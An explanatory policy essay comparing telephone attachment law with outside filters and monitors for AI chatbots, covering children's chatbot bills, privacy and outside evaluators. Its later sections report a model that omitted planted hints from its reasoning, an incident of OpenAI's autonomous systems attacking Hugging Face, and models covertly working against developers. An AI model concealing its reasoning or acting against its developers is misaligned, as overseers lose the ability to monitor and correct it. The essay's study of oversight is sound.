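The FCC adopted registration in October 1975, in what became Part 68 of its rules. The programme took up 112 pages of procedures and technical specifications. Equipment that met them could connect directly, while unregistered equipment still needed a box. State regulators challenged the programme in court and lost in 1977, which helps explain why so many boxes were still in use in 1978.

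Part 68 protects the network against four harms, which section 68.3 defines. The current wording is in eCFR's *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations:

- electrical hazards to the telephone company's staff
- damage to its equipment
- malfunction of its billing equipment
- worse service for anyone other than the device's user and the person at the other end of the call

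The last item settles a question that the Hush-A-Phone case had left rather vague. A telephone that makes its owner sound muffled does not cause harm under Part 68, even though the listener suffers. Buyers can decide for themselves whether they want one.

Approval works in five steps:

1. Someone turns the harms into technical limits that a laboratory can measure. The FCC presumes that the published limits are valid, but people can appeal against them.
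2. The manufacturer shows that its product complies. It can apply to an accredited certification body, which normally tests one unmodified sample of each type, or it can issue its own declaration. Certification bodies later retest a few of the types they have approved and report any failures to the FCC.
3. The manufacturer labels the equipment with identifying information. If the telephone company asks, the customer has to pass on this information and say which line the equipment is on.
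4. One party takes responsibility for compliance. It is usually the certificate holder or, for a product with its own declaration, the manufacturer or importer. Anyone in the United States who modifies the equipment without that party's authority becomes responsible for it.
5. The telephone company provides, on request, any further technical information that a device needs in order to work with its network.

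A telephone company can temporarily cut off equipment that causes harm, within limits set by a separate rule on how it does so. It cannot refuse an approved device just because it would rather sell the customer its own.

Part 68 also lets an unapproved device connect through approved protective circuitry. The protective box therefore remained an option, but it no longer had to come from AT&T.

A right to connect is of little use if the telephone company never publishes its terms. The Mebane Telephone Company, a small North Carolina firm, argued that the FCC could not make it file a tariff for customers' equipment, and that without a tariff nobody could connect. The FCC rejected this argument in May 1975, according to History of Computer Communications.

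### What happened to the rules

In March 1977 Paul Henson, chairman of United Telecommunications, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that every basic single-line service include one telephone that the telephone company owned and maintained. Supporters argued that this would preserve the company's responsibility for the whole connection, improve safety and help keep local rates down. The FCC studied the idea at the request of two senior members of Congress and declined to adopt it in August 1978.

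The proposal had the advantage of making faults easier to trace. If a call crackled on the customer's own telephone but not on the company's, the fault was probably in the customer's telephone. But customers could get most of that benefit by borrowing a company telephone for five minutes instead of renting one permanently. An AI provider likewise has no need to make customers pay for its own control, because they can trace a fault by switching off the outside control.

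By 2001 the FCC no longer wanted to write the technical limits itself. In *2000 Biennial Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules and Regulations* (2001), it replaced about 130 pages of technical criteria with a few pages of principles. It gave the job of publishing detailed limits to a new industry body, the Administrative Council for Terminal Attachments. The council publishes limits that accredited standards organisations develop, and it keeps a database of approved equipment. The FCC stopped approving equipment but continued to enforce the rules and settle disputes that the industry could not.

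The FCC relied on manufacturers and telephone companies both wanting a working network. It also required balanced membership on the council, which matters because the two groups can disagree about how strict a limit should be. The handover came after about 25 years of government registration, by which time the limits were familiar. AI providers and the makers of outside controls have no such history.

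The FCC has since removed some of Part 68 in a wider repeal of old telephone rules. It adopted the repeal in *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025), which covered 386 rules and requirements, and published the exact changes in *Deleting Obsolete and Duplicative Wireline Rules* (2026). The cuts to Part 68 mostly affect hearing-aid rules and expired deadlines. They leave the four harms, the approval requirement and the duty to provide technical information in place.

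Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, mainly because the public had only 20 days to respond to so many changes, some of which affected deaf and blind people. Only two parties commented, and the one that objected was concerned about accounting reports. The repeal took effect on June 15, 2026, as the FCC confirmed in *Wireline Competition Bureau Finds No Significant Adverse Comments on Direct Final Rule* (2026).

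A separate order in March 2026 ended telephone companies' duty to file notices of short-term network changes with the FCC. It also ended the process through which connected service providers could object. The companies must still post public notice of planned changes, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted R&O Modernizing Networks and Services* (2026). AI providers could at least post public notice of planned changes that might break an outside control.

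### Connectors for AI services

AI providers already supply several kinds of connector. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, offer large business customers a compliance interface that lets the customer's own software collect records of how employees use the service. A provider may also keep a list of partners whose products it has agreed to work with. OpenClaw's route through Claude Code is a connector of a sort, because it depends on Anthropic's software.

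Under an open standard, someone publishes the format or the limits, and any developer can build a control that meets them. The format that Claude Code and Codex share for technical records is a small example. But a shared format only makes a connection possible, and registration would also require the provider to accept any control that passed.

| | Provider's connector | Approved partner list | Open registration |
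|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The customer, if the provider charges for the connector | The partner, for the approval process, and then its customers | The control's maker, for testing |
| Who can refuse | The provider, by limiting or withdrawing the connector | The provider, product by product | The tester, if the control fails a published limit |
| What the provider learns | Who uses the connector and what passes through it | The same, and possibly how a competitor's product works | What the control is and who is responsible for it |
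| What the control's maker learns | Whatever the provider chooses to pass on | Possibly more, under a private agreement | Everything in the published standard |

One advantage of Bell's box over a partner list was that AT&T did not have to inspect a competitor's equipment, because the box screened the signals from any equipment. A provider that approves each partner may ask for design details, and it may sell a similar product itself. If it needs a detailed inspection for security reasons, an independent tester could do it and tell the provider only whether the product passed.

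A small school with no technical staff may want to know which filters the provider has checked, and it can find out quickly from a list. The list causes a problem only when products that are not on it cannot connect. A provider can avoid much of this by publishing its entry requirements, applying them to its own controls, and giving each rejected maker written reasons.

A connector can also be in the wrong place. Suppose a women's refuge uses a chatbot to draft letters to landlords and wants a filter to remove residents' names before the provider receives them. A connector inside the provider's systems can't do this, because the text has already arrived. The refuge needs a filter on its own computers or network. However, an auditor who wants to know how the provider handled a request inside its systems may have to use the provider's connector.

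In that case, the auditor also depends on the provider to decide what goes into the records. Bell's box passed or blocked a signal, and Bell had little to gain by hiding part of a call. An AI provider might leave failed requests or its own errors out of the records to save space or avoid embarrassment. The provider should publish a list of what the connector leaves out and let an outside tester check that list with requests whose results are already known.

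### Choosing between them

The 1970 panel's third finding is a good basis for choosing. If engineers can describe a harm precisely enough for others to design around it, the provider can publish a limit and accept any control that meets that limit. If they can't yet, a connector may be safer.

Several of the harms AI providers complain of pass this test, including excessive load and careless handling of keys and records. Copying the model is harder to handle this way because it depends on what someone later does with the answers. A provider could reasonably require a connector for a control that collects answers from thousands of accounts, while letting a filter on one user's screen connect without one.

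Cost matters too, and it affects large and small makers differently. Suppose a company sells a filter that removes patients' names from dentists' questions. The provider's connector costs $3 a month for each user. Registration costs $9,000 for the first test and $500 for each of six updates a year.

| | 50 users | 400 users |
|---|---|---|
| Connector, each year | $1,800 | $14,400 |
| Registration, first year | $12,000 | $12,000 |
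| Registration, each later year | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The connector is cheaper with 50 users, even in later years, but with 400, registration is cheaper from the start. If a provider offers both, a new maker can start with the connector and register once it has enough customers. The panel allowed for such a combination, and Part 68 still includes one.

The telephone model fits worst when filters are updated. A certification body can test one telephone because the others of its type are the same and will probably stay the same for years. A filter's maker may change it every week, and a full laboratory test each time would be slow and expensive. For a small update, the maker could declare that the filter still meets the limits and run published automatic tests. It would return to the laboratory only when it changes how the filter connects or what the filter sends.

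Part 68's rule on modifications would also help with open-source controls, which anyone can alter. If a school changes a registered filter so that it sends every question twice, the school, not the volunteer who wrote the original, should be responsible for the extra load.

If the provider insists on a connector for now, it should charge no more than the connector costs to run, and nothing if the connector mainly protects the provider. It should also set a date by which it will publish limits that would let others connect without the connector. The FCC set no such date when it let AT&T's tariffs take effect in 1969, and it took almost seven years to adopt an alternative.

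## Attach a filter

Where a filter connects and what it has to read determine what it needs from a provider. The Phonemaster 1040, the call blocker in the California case, needed very little because it read only the dialled digits. A filter for an AI service usually has to judge what a message means, so it needs more access and makes more mistakes.

### Phonetele's call blocker

Phonetele made the Phonemaster and sold it mainly to medium-sized and large companies that wanted to limit calls by their employees or customers, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Phonetele, Inc. v. American Tel. & Tel. Co* (1989). The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 78894* (1971) explains how the device worked. It sat between an office's extensions and its outside lines. When an employee dialled a blocked area code or exchange, the device stopped the call and the employee heard a pulsing tone.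 The switchboard operator could still call anywhere. If the device failed, the office could bypass it with a switch or unplug it.

Collins Foods International had a Phonemaster at its plant in Culver City. General Telephone Company of California threatened to end the plant's telephone service unless it stopped using the device by 5 p.m. on January 15, 1971. Phonetele complained to the California Public Utilities Commission the same day. None of General's rules then required a company connector for such equipment, according to the commission's *Decision No. 79878* (1972). General filed new tariffs in February, but those did not mention call blockers either.

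General's chief engineer testified that no customer could attach equipment without a company connector, then reluctantly admitted that General already let some do so. During the hearings General produced three connector designs. The first was heavy and reportedly expensive. The second repeated work the Phonemaster already did, which made the whole arrangement less reliable. The third was small but had no bypass, about which General's witness said, "I had not given it any thought." A fault in this connector would have stopped incoming as well as outgoing calls.

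The California Public Utilities Commission ruled for Phonetele in July 1971, then changed its mind a year later in *Decision No. 80247* (1972). The telephone companies' connector cost $24 to install and $1.80 a month, or $132 over five years, until the commission ordered the companies to supply it free. The Supreme Court of California, which annulled the 1972 decision, found that only one of the listed defects concerned the telephone system as a whole. This was the Phonemaster's lack of a time delay, which could misdirect calls or cause wrong bills. But the commission had told the companies to add the delay to their connector where needed, so the connector apparently did not yet prevent that fault.

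Phonetele also sued AT&T under the antitrust laws in December 1974, claiming more than $30 million in damages. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed in *Phonetele, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1981), because filing a tariff with a regulator did not automatically protect AT&T. The court also allowed AT&T a defence if it had reasonably believed at the time that the connector was necessary to prevent real harm. AT&T won on that defence, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the result in 1989.

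These outcomes are compatible because the California court asked whether anyone had shown actual or probable harm, while the antitrust courts asked whether AT&T had reasonable grounds for its rule. An AI provider could likewise have to allow a filter without owing the filter's maker anything for the years it refused.

### How an AI filter works

The simplest filter applies fixed rules, such as looking for a particular word, a web address or a pattern like the digits of a payment card. Rules are fast and predictable, but they miss anything phrased differently. A rule against the word "bet" won't catch a question about odds on Saturday's match, and a badly written one will block "alphabet".

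A classifier is a model trained on examples that people have labelled, such as messages that do or don't encourage self-harm. It gives each new message a score, and the filter blocks messages that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. The main AI model can also check its own answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) includes this method in a survey of twenty ways to govern a model while it runs.

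Filters can check what the user sends, what the model returns, or both. Checking the user's message can stop private details before they reach the provider. Checking the answer is necessary when a harmless question gets a harmful reply, as when a pupil asks for the plot of a novel and receives a detailed description of a suicide. Either check may need the earlier conversation, because a question like "How much would it take?" is ordinary if the user has been discussing paint but alarming if the subject was sleeping pills.

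Checking answers also causes a delay. Most chatbots display text as the model produces it, but a filter can't check a sentence it hasn't received. Suppose a model produces 50 tokens a second. A filter that checks 100 tokens at a time adds at least two seconds before the first words appear. If it waits for a whole 600-token answer, the user waits 12 seconds. The filter could show the text immediately and remove it if it fails the check, but by then the user may have read it.

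When an agent can act, a filter can check its actions as well as its words. Ansari reports that the major providers let developers define which inputs each tool accepts, and some offer a step for a person to approve an action. A rule that an agent may not spend more than $50 is much easier to apply correctly than a rule against bad financial advice.

### Where a filter can connect

The table starts with the connection points closest to the user. A network proxy is a computer that passes on all the traffic of a school, office or home. An API gateway passes on the requests that a customer's own software sends to a model.

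| Connection point | What a filter can see and block | What it needs from the provider | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Which apps are open and for how long; sometimes the text on the screen | Usually nothing | The user picks up another device |
| Browser | Text on the chatbot's web page, before sending and after arrival | A page that software can read, and terms that allow it | A redesigned page, the provider's separate app, or new browser rules of the kind that weakened ad blockers |
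| Network proxy | Which services people use; messages only if the proxy can decrypt them | An app that accepts a proxy's decryption | Mobile data, or an app that rejects the proxy |
| API gateway | Complete requests and answers from the customer's software | API access and a stable, published format | A change of format, or staff who use the consumer app |
| Harness | The conversation and each action before the harness carries it out | A place in the provider's harness for outside checks, or permission to use another harness | An update, or a ban on outside harnesses |
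| Tool connection | What the agent sends to one tool, such as an email account | A documented format for tool requests | Another tool that can do the same thing |
| Provider-run setting | Potentially every message on the account, on any device | The setting itself | The provider changes or withdraws it |

It is sensible to attach a filter as close to the user as possible, at a point where it can still read what it has to judge, because this requires the least from the provider. For example, a public library that lends out 12 laptops might not want chatbots to give borrowers gambling tips. A filter on the library's network would stop working for any laptop that a borrower took home. Blocking chatbots on the laptops would work anywhere, but it would also prevent borrowers from using them for help with a job application. A browser extension can read the chatbot's answers and hide only the gambling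 tips, as long as the library also prevents borrowers from installing the chatbot's app.

A filter that rewrites messages, unlike one that only blocks them, can alter data that the provider needs back unchanged. Anthropic and Google cryptographically sign some of a model's intermediate reasoning, which lets their systems check that nobody has altered it when the customer's software sends it back. Ansari notes that Google's Gemini 3 Pro returns an error if a required signature is missing. An employer's gateway that deletes clients' names from everything it handles could therefore stop a conversation from continuing. The provider can prevent this by publishing a list of which parts a filter may change and which it must leave alone.

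An outside filter cannot check material that the provider withholds from the customer. OpenAI, for example, supplies only summaries of its models' reasoning, as a safety measure. For most purposes this matters little, since a parent or employer can judge the answer and the proposed action. If a customer needs the full reasoning checked, the provider would have to do it.

### Filters that customers write and filters that providers run

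Ansari used documents from May 2026 to compare the filtering that four large companies offered to business customers. Amazon and Google sell access to models, including some made by other companies, through Bedrock and Vertex AI respectively.

| Service | What the customer controls | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Settings and thresholds for listed kinds of harm | The filter, which costs extra |
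| Google Vertex AI | One of five blocking levels for each of four kinds of harm | The filter, plus checks that the customer can't change, such as those for child sexual abuse material |
| OpenAI | When to send text to a free classifier, and what to do with the result | The classifier |
| Anthropic | How its own software responds when Claude refuses | The policy and the filter |

The provider runs the filter in every case, so none of these is quite an outside control. OpenAI's arrangement comes closest, because the customer chooses whether its own software blocks, warns or does nothing. OpenAI's tools for building agents also let developers add their own checks on inputs, outputs and tool use.

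Customers who write their own filters can enforce rules that no provider would think of. A chemistry teacher may want a chatbot to explain titration but not to solve the four problems on Friday's test. The teacher cannot set that rule with Google's four categories (hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material), but could put the four problems in a filter on Thursday and remove them after the test.

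A provider's filter has the advantage that users can't easily remove it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues for keeping powerful models on the developer's computers because people who have the model itself can strip out limits on its use. When the model stays with the developer, the developer can enforce those limits, change them as it learns more, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe.

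That is a good argument for making a provider's filters the minimum for everyone, but not for refusing additional filters, which leave that minimum in place. Shevlane also points out that structured access need not concentrate power in technology companies, because other organisations could decide on access or governments could regulate the companies.

Ansari rated filtering against four kinds of people who might defeat a control (the developer, the business deploying the model, the ordinary user and someone who retrains the model), each at three levels of skill. He judged it adequate in two of the twelve combinations, partly effective in five and inadequate in five. Filtering works best when the business wants it to work and the user is not very skilled. That usually describes a primary school but not a firm worried about a dishonest engineer.

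### What the error rates mean

The best published results come from providers' tests of their own filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check questions and answers, chiefly for help with weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic tested them on 10,000 prompts designed to get past Claude's safeguards. Of these, 86 percent succeeded without the filters and 4.4 percent with them. The filters raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7 percent.

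A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused only 0.05 percent of real traffic. It also used much less computing power, because a small classifier screened every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

Anthropic could define its target fairly precisely and train the filters on a large scale. A school that wants to catch bullying has a vaguer target, because the same insult may be cruel between two pupils and a joke between two others. A filter's maker should therefore publish error rates for the subject and age group the filter is meant for, measured on messages it did not use to build the filter.

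Even a fairly accurate filter can block more harmless messages than harmful ones. Suppose a district's schools send 50,000 messages a day to a chatbot, of which 0.5 percent are harmful. Suppose too that the filter catches 90 percent of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 250 | 49,750 |
| Blocked | 225 | About 498 |
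| Let through | 25 | About 49,252 |

About 69 percent of the blocked messages are harmless, because the filter checks far more harmless messages than harmful ones. Reviewing each blocked message for 30 seconds would take a staff member about six hours a day. If the filter wrongly blocked only 0.1 percent of harmless messages, it would block about 50 of them a day, and the review would take a little over two hours.

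Adding a filter to a service that already has one lets fewer harmful messages through but blocks more harmless ones. If the provider's filter and the district's each had the original error rates and made their mistakes independently, together they would let through two or three harmful messages a day and block about 990 harmless ones. Real filters tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the second one would probably add less protection and fewer wrongful blocks than this.

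A wrongful block mostly harms pupils, so it is mainly for the district to decide whether the protection is worth that harm. The provider wants to avoid being blamed for the block, so it can reasonably require an outside filter to show a message such as "Your school's filter stopped this answer", much as the Phonemaster sounded a tone. The district should also be able to bypass a filter that has failed, preferably without letting every pupil do the same.

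### Children and chatbots

The main dispute over filters is now about children's use of chatbots. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports on a Colorado girl, Juliana, who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. It also reports that technology companies were trying to word state safety laws to exempt some of their main products. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026).

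OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. After a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice and image generation. OpenAI may alert the parent if it detects signs of serious distress, but it does not normally let the parent read the conversations.

For many families this is enough. It works on every device where the teenager uses that account, and no other company receives the messages. But a teenager can use ChatGPT without signing in, or open a second account. A parent whose children use three chatbots also has to learn three sets of controls, and each provider decides what counts as distress. Outside safety software could apply one family's rules to all three, if the providers let it connect.

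One serious objection from providers is that an outside filter could prevent them from responding to a suicidal child. California already requires chatbot companies to have procedures for detecting and responding to users who express suicidal thoughts (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). If the filter deletes a child's message about suicide before it leaves the computer, the provider never sees the message and its procedure never starts. The child may get a blank screen when they most need an answer. A provider can fairly insist that the filter either pass these messages on or immediately show the child where to get help.

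### Whether any bill opens an interface

*Sammy’s Law* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced by Senators Husted, Britt and Warner, is the US bill closest to a right of attachment. It would require large social media platforms to give outside safety software a real-time interface. The software could manage a child's messages, content and settings "in the same manner as is available to the child" and collect copies of the child's data at least once an hour. Britt was still promoting the bill in July (Knowles, 2026, *Britt pushes bipartisan Sammy’s Law to give parents new online safety tools*).

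The bill covers services on which children can share text, pictures or video with other users whom they know only through the service. It would not cover an ordinary chatbot, where a child talks only to a model. A chatbot app that added a public feed or group chats with strangers might be covered, but only if it had more than 100 million monthly users or over $1 billion in yearly revenue. A Texas bill also called *Sammy's Law* is likewise limited to large social media platforms.

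Even if Congress extended the Senate bill to chatbots, the bill might not support a true filter, because it guarantees the software only what the child can do. The software could delete a conversation or change a setting, but it would have no guaranteed way to inspect an answer before it appears, since a child can't do that. A version for AI services would have to require that the software receive each answer before the child does, and specify how long it may hold the answer back.

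The chatbot bills in Congress would make the provider responsible for the controls instead. The CHATBOT Act would require AI companies to set up "family accounts", compulsory for children under 13 and optional for teenagers, according to *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill to Protect Kids on AI Chatbot Platforms*, from Senator Brian Schatz's office. The Senate Commerce Committee passed the bill unanimously, according to its announcement, *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

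The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), from Senators Curtis and Schiff, would require providers to offer parental settings and, in most cases, to alert a linked parent when a child is at imminent risk of suicide. It would also bar providers from sharing information gathered for this purpose with third parties, except as needed to send the alert. This would keep a child's words from advertisers, but it could also stop a provider from sharing a warning sign with safety software the family has chosen. A narrow exception for software the family authorises would solve this.

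Provider-run controls are simpler to enforce, since a regulator can hold one company responsible for them. But they leave families dependent on companies that, by McQue's account, have been seeking exemptions for their own products. Congress could require every provider to offer both a basic set of controls and an interface for families who want other controls.

### The privacy objections

Outside safety software may give another company access to some of the most private things a child writes. *Sammy's Law* is meant to limit this danger by requiring the software companies to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. A registered company could use the data only to protect the child, could never sell it, and would have to delete most of it within five days. An independent firm would audit the company every year, and the agency could suspend or deregister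 the company. A platform that followed the law in good faith would not be liable for damages from handing over the data.

These rules resemble telephone registration but have different requirements. Under Part 68, a device is tested for harm to the network. The registration conditions in *Sammy's Law* cover a company's ownership, its handling of data and what it tells families, but they do not require the software to detect danger accurately. A registered company could therefore sell a filter that blocked 10 percent of harmless messages. On 200 harmless messages a week, that would be 20 mistakes, and a parent who received an alert for each one would soon be reading a lot of ordinary conversation.

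The bill also lets a parent authorise the software for a child under 13, but from 13 to 16 the child has to authorise it, which some parents may not expect. This protects a teenager's privacy, but it also lets a teenager in danger refuse the software. The SAFE KIDS Act would instead have providers tell children in advance that a parent may receive alerts, and it allows an exception where an alert would not be in the child's best interest.

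Rules for children can also reduce adults' privacy. The SAFE KIDS Act would require providers to treat every user as a child until they establish that the user is an adult, so a 50-year-old might have to go through an age check before using a chatbot normally. Ambrose considers age verification one of several ineffective ideas borrowed from social media laws, and prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

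In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects to a bill that would fix teenagers without a family account at the most protective settings. A 17-year-old whose parents were content to let her use a chatbot freely would still need them to set up and supervise an account. Outside filters would better suit families with different views, as long as the filters remained optional.

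A well-designed filter can avoid some of these problems without any new law. Suppose a father installs a browser extension that checks his 11-year-old daughter's chatbot conversations with a small classifier on the family's own computer. When it blocks something, it shows her the reason and shows him only the category and the time. No company besides the chatbot's provider receives her messages, and the provider only has to avoid blocking the extension. The small classifier may be less accurate than a large one on a company's servers, and it doesn't cover the chatbot's app on her phone. For that, her father would need the provider's own controls or an interface that the provider agreed to open.

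## Attach a monitor

In 1947, nine years before Hush-A-Phone won in court, the FCC ruled that telephone customers could record their calls on their own machines under two conditions. The telephone company had to supply, install and maintain the connector between the line and the recorder, and a warning tone had to sound at intervals so that the other person knew about the recording.

The connector and the tone protected the telephone line and the person at the other end, respectively. Tran notes that the FCC relied heavily on the recorder ruling when it rejected the Hush-A-Phone in 1955. But a recorder affects the other person differently from the Hush-A-Phone's cup, because they may not notice the recorder and the recording outlasts the call.

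The tone did not give the other person a veto. They could hang up, or stay on the line and be careful about what they said.

An AI monitor raises the same two issues: whether it can harm the provider's systems, and whether the people whose words it records know about it. The provider is well placed to judge the risk to its systems but has no special authority over whether people are told about the recording. It can still reasonably make notice a condition of connecting, as the FCC did.

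### What a monitor can record

Suppose a hotel lets an AI agent handle refunds, and a guest's $420 goes to the wrong card. A monitor could have recorded the prompt (what the guest asked for) and the output (what the agent wrote back). It could also have recorded the tool call (the request the agent sent to the payment system, including the card number) and the action (what the payment system then did).

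These records can conflict. The agent may have written "Your refund is on its way" after the payment system rejected the request. A monitor that keeps only the conversation would miss the rejection, so the hotel also needs a record from the payment system.

No outside monitor can see everything. The hotel can't see how the provider trained the model, how the provider's staff use it, or what it does for other customers. It may not be able to see the model's reasoning either. Many models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, but some providers withhold this text, called a chain of thought, or supply only a summary.

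When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it explained why it would hide the model's raw reasoning from customers. It wanted to be able to read the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating users. That meant not training the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and OpenAI did not want to show customers the unpolished result. It also mentioned competitive advantage. A rival could learn more from a model's reasoning than from its answers alone.

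Simon Willison objected at the time that hiding how a model handled a prompt was a step backwards for the people building on it. OpenAI also bills customers for the hidden text as output. A summary may leave out the sentence that explains a mistake.

OpenAI's safety reason is a good reason not to show raw reasoning to everybody, but a weaker one for withholding it from an auditor who has agreed to confidentiality. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made an exception for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and let it read the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

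The hotel doesn't need the model's raw reasoning, because the tool call already contains the wrong card number. Raw reasoning also doesn't fully show what a model is doing. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints that researchers had planted in its questions, it mentioned them in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

### An employer logs its staff

Wiretap law can apply when someone reads messages passing between other people. US federal law generally requires the consent of only one party, but some states require everyone's. The law firm Weil's *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied To Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a 1967 California statute requires a third party to get consent from all parties before reading a message in transit. People can sue for $5,000 per violation. California courts generally agree that this part of the statute does not apply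 to the parties themselves, so whether a monitor's maker needs everyone's consent depends largely on whether it counts as a third party.

Google faced this question over software that handles calls for businesses and can transcribe them. It argued that it only supplied a tool, like a tape recorder. In February 2025 a federal court in California asked whether Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. Google's terms allowed this if the business consented, so the court found that the callers had adequately alleged a violation. In August another judge applied the same test to ConverseNow, whose voice assistant takes orders for companies such as Domino's. ConverseNow's privacy policy mentioned using information from calls to improve its products. Some courts are more lenient and ask whether the company actually used information from the calls.

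Suppose a travel agency in Sacramento installs a monitoring company's software, which logs every message as staff answer customers' live chats with help from an AI assistant. The staff have signed a policy that permits this, but the customers have not agreed to it. If 300 customers sued and a court counted one violation per customer, the damages would be $1.5 million.

The agency can reduce the risk by telling customers about the log before they type anything. It should also choose a monitor whose maker has neither the right nor the technical means to use the text for its own purposes. Preferably, the log should be kept on the agency's computers. The AI provider may also keep a copy, and the agency should find out for how long.

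The law is less clear when an employee talks only to the AI. The provider might claim to be a party to the conversation whose consent the employer needs, but that claim would be awkward for a provider that sells employers logs of the same conversations.

Since staff may not feel free to refuse, the employer should also limit what it records. To find out who leaked a file, it needs the file's name, the time and the account, which it can log without keeping any conversations. If it keeps conversations, it can require managers to give a written reason before opening one, and log who opened it.

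### A parent reads a child's chats

OpenAI's parental controls normally don't let a parent read a teenager's conversations. A parent who wants to read them has to use the child's device or install outside software.

In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, accepted that a parent can sometimes consent on a child's behalf to the recording of the child's telephone calls. The parent must believe in good faith, and on objectively reasonable grounds, that the recording is necessary and in the child's best interest. The case concerned a 14-year-old's calls, and it does not settle how a state with stricter consent rules would treat recording a child's conversations with a chatbot.

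The court's standard is useful even where no wiretap law applies. A mother has good grounds to look at the conversations if her 13-year-old has stopped sleeping and spends most of each night talking to a chatbot, but a father doesn't have good grounds if he wants to know what his 16-year-old says about him.

The mother also has to decide where the copies go. A program that saves them only on the family's computer keeps them from the monitoring company, though the chatbot's provider still has its own copy. She could set the program to delete everything after two weeks, and she could remove the program once her daughter is sleeping again.

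The log may also include other children's messages, for instance if the daughter pastes in a group chat and asks what her friends meant. As with the client emails in the bookkeeper's case, the monitor should leave pasted text out of the log unless the mother has a specific reason to need it.

The equivalent of the warning tone would be an icon that stays on the screen while the monitor runs. The drawback is that a child who sees it may borrow a friend's phone. For ordinary worries, the child should still know about the monitor, but secret monitoring might be justified for a short time if, for example, a parent has evidence that an adult is using the chatbot account to reach the child.

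### A researcher tests a public service

A researcher who saves a model's answers to her own test questions usually records no other person's words. Consent and wiretap law matter to her mainly if she collects real users' conversations, in which case she needs their permission and secure storage for the data.

Her main legal risks come from the provider's terms and from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Weil describes a 2021 Supreme Court ruling that people who are allowed to reach information do not exceed their authorised access just by using it for an improper purpose. That should help a researcher who asks unusual questions through her own account. But a federal appeals court found in 2016 that a company had broken the law when it got round a block on its internet address. A researcher who loses her account and opens another under a false name therefore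 takes a bigger risk.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. AI companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. They would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, perhaps with an independent body deciding who qualifies. Companies could reasonably worry that attackers would call themselves researchers. An independent reviewer would help, since it could check a test plan before testing begins.

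These were requests for voluntary promises, and the official protections are limited too. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the hacking law, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on AI trustworthiness from the rules against bypassing digital locks. It was not persuaded that those rules were the researchers' main obstacle. The next exemptions are due in 2027.

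For now, a researcher should ask for written permission that names the account, the kinds of test and the dates. If the provider refuses, she can still publish the refusal.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone who tests only the public service can't see problems that arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

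Anthropic began giving METR "employee-like access" in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms in the table come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

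| Assessor | Scope | Redaction | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories, and decides what falls within them | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; they can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently |
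| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception, with raw reasoning from a few models | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information | One report, with no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work.

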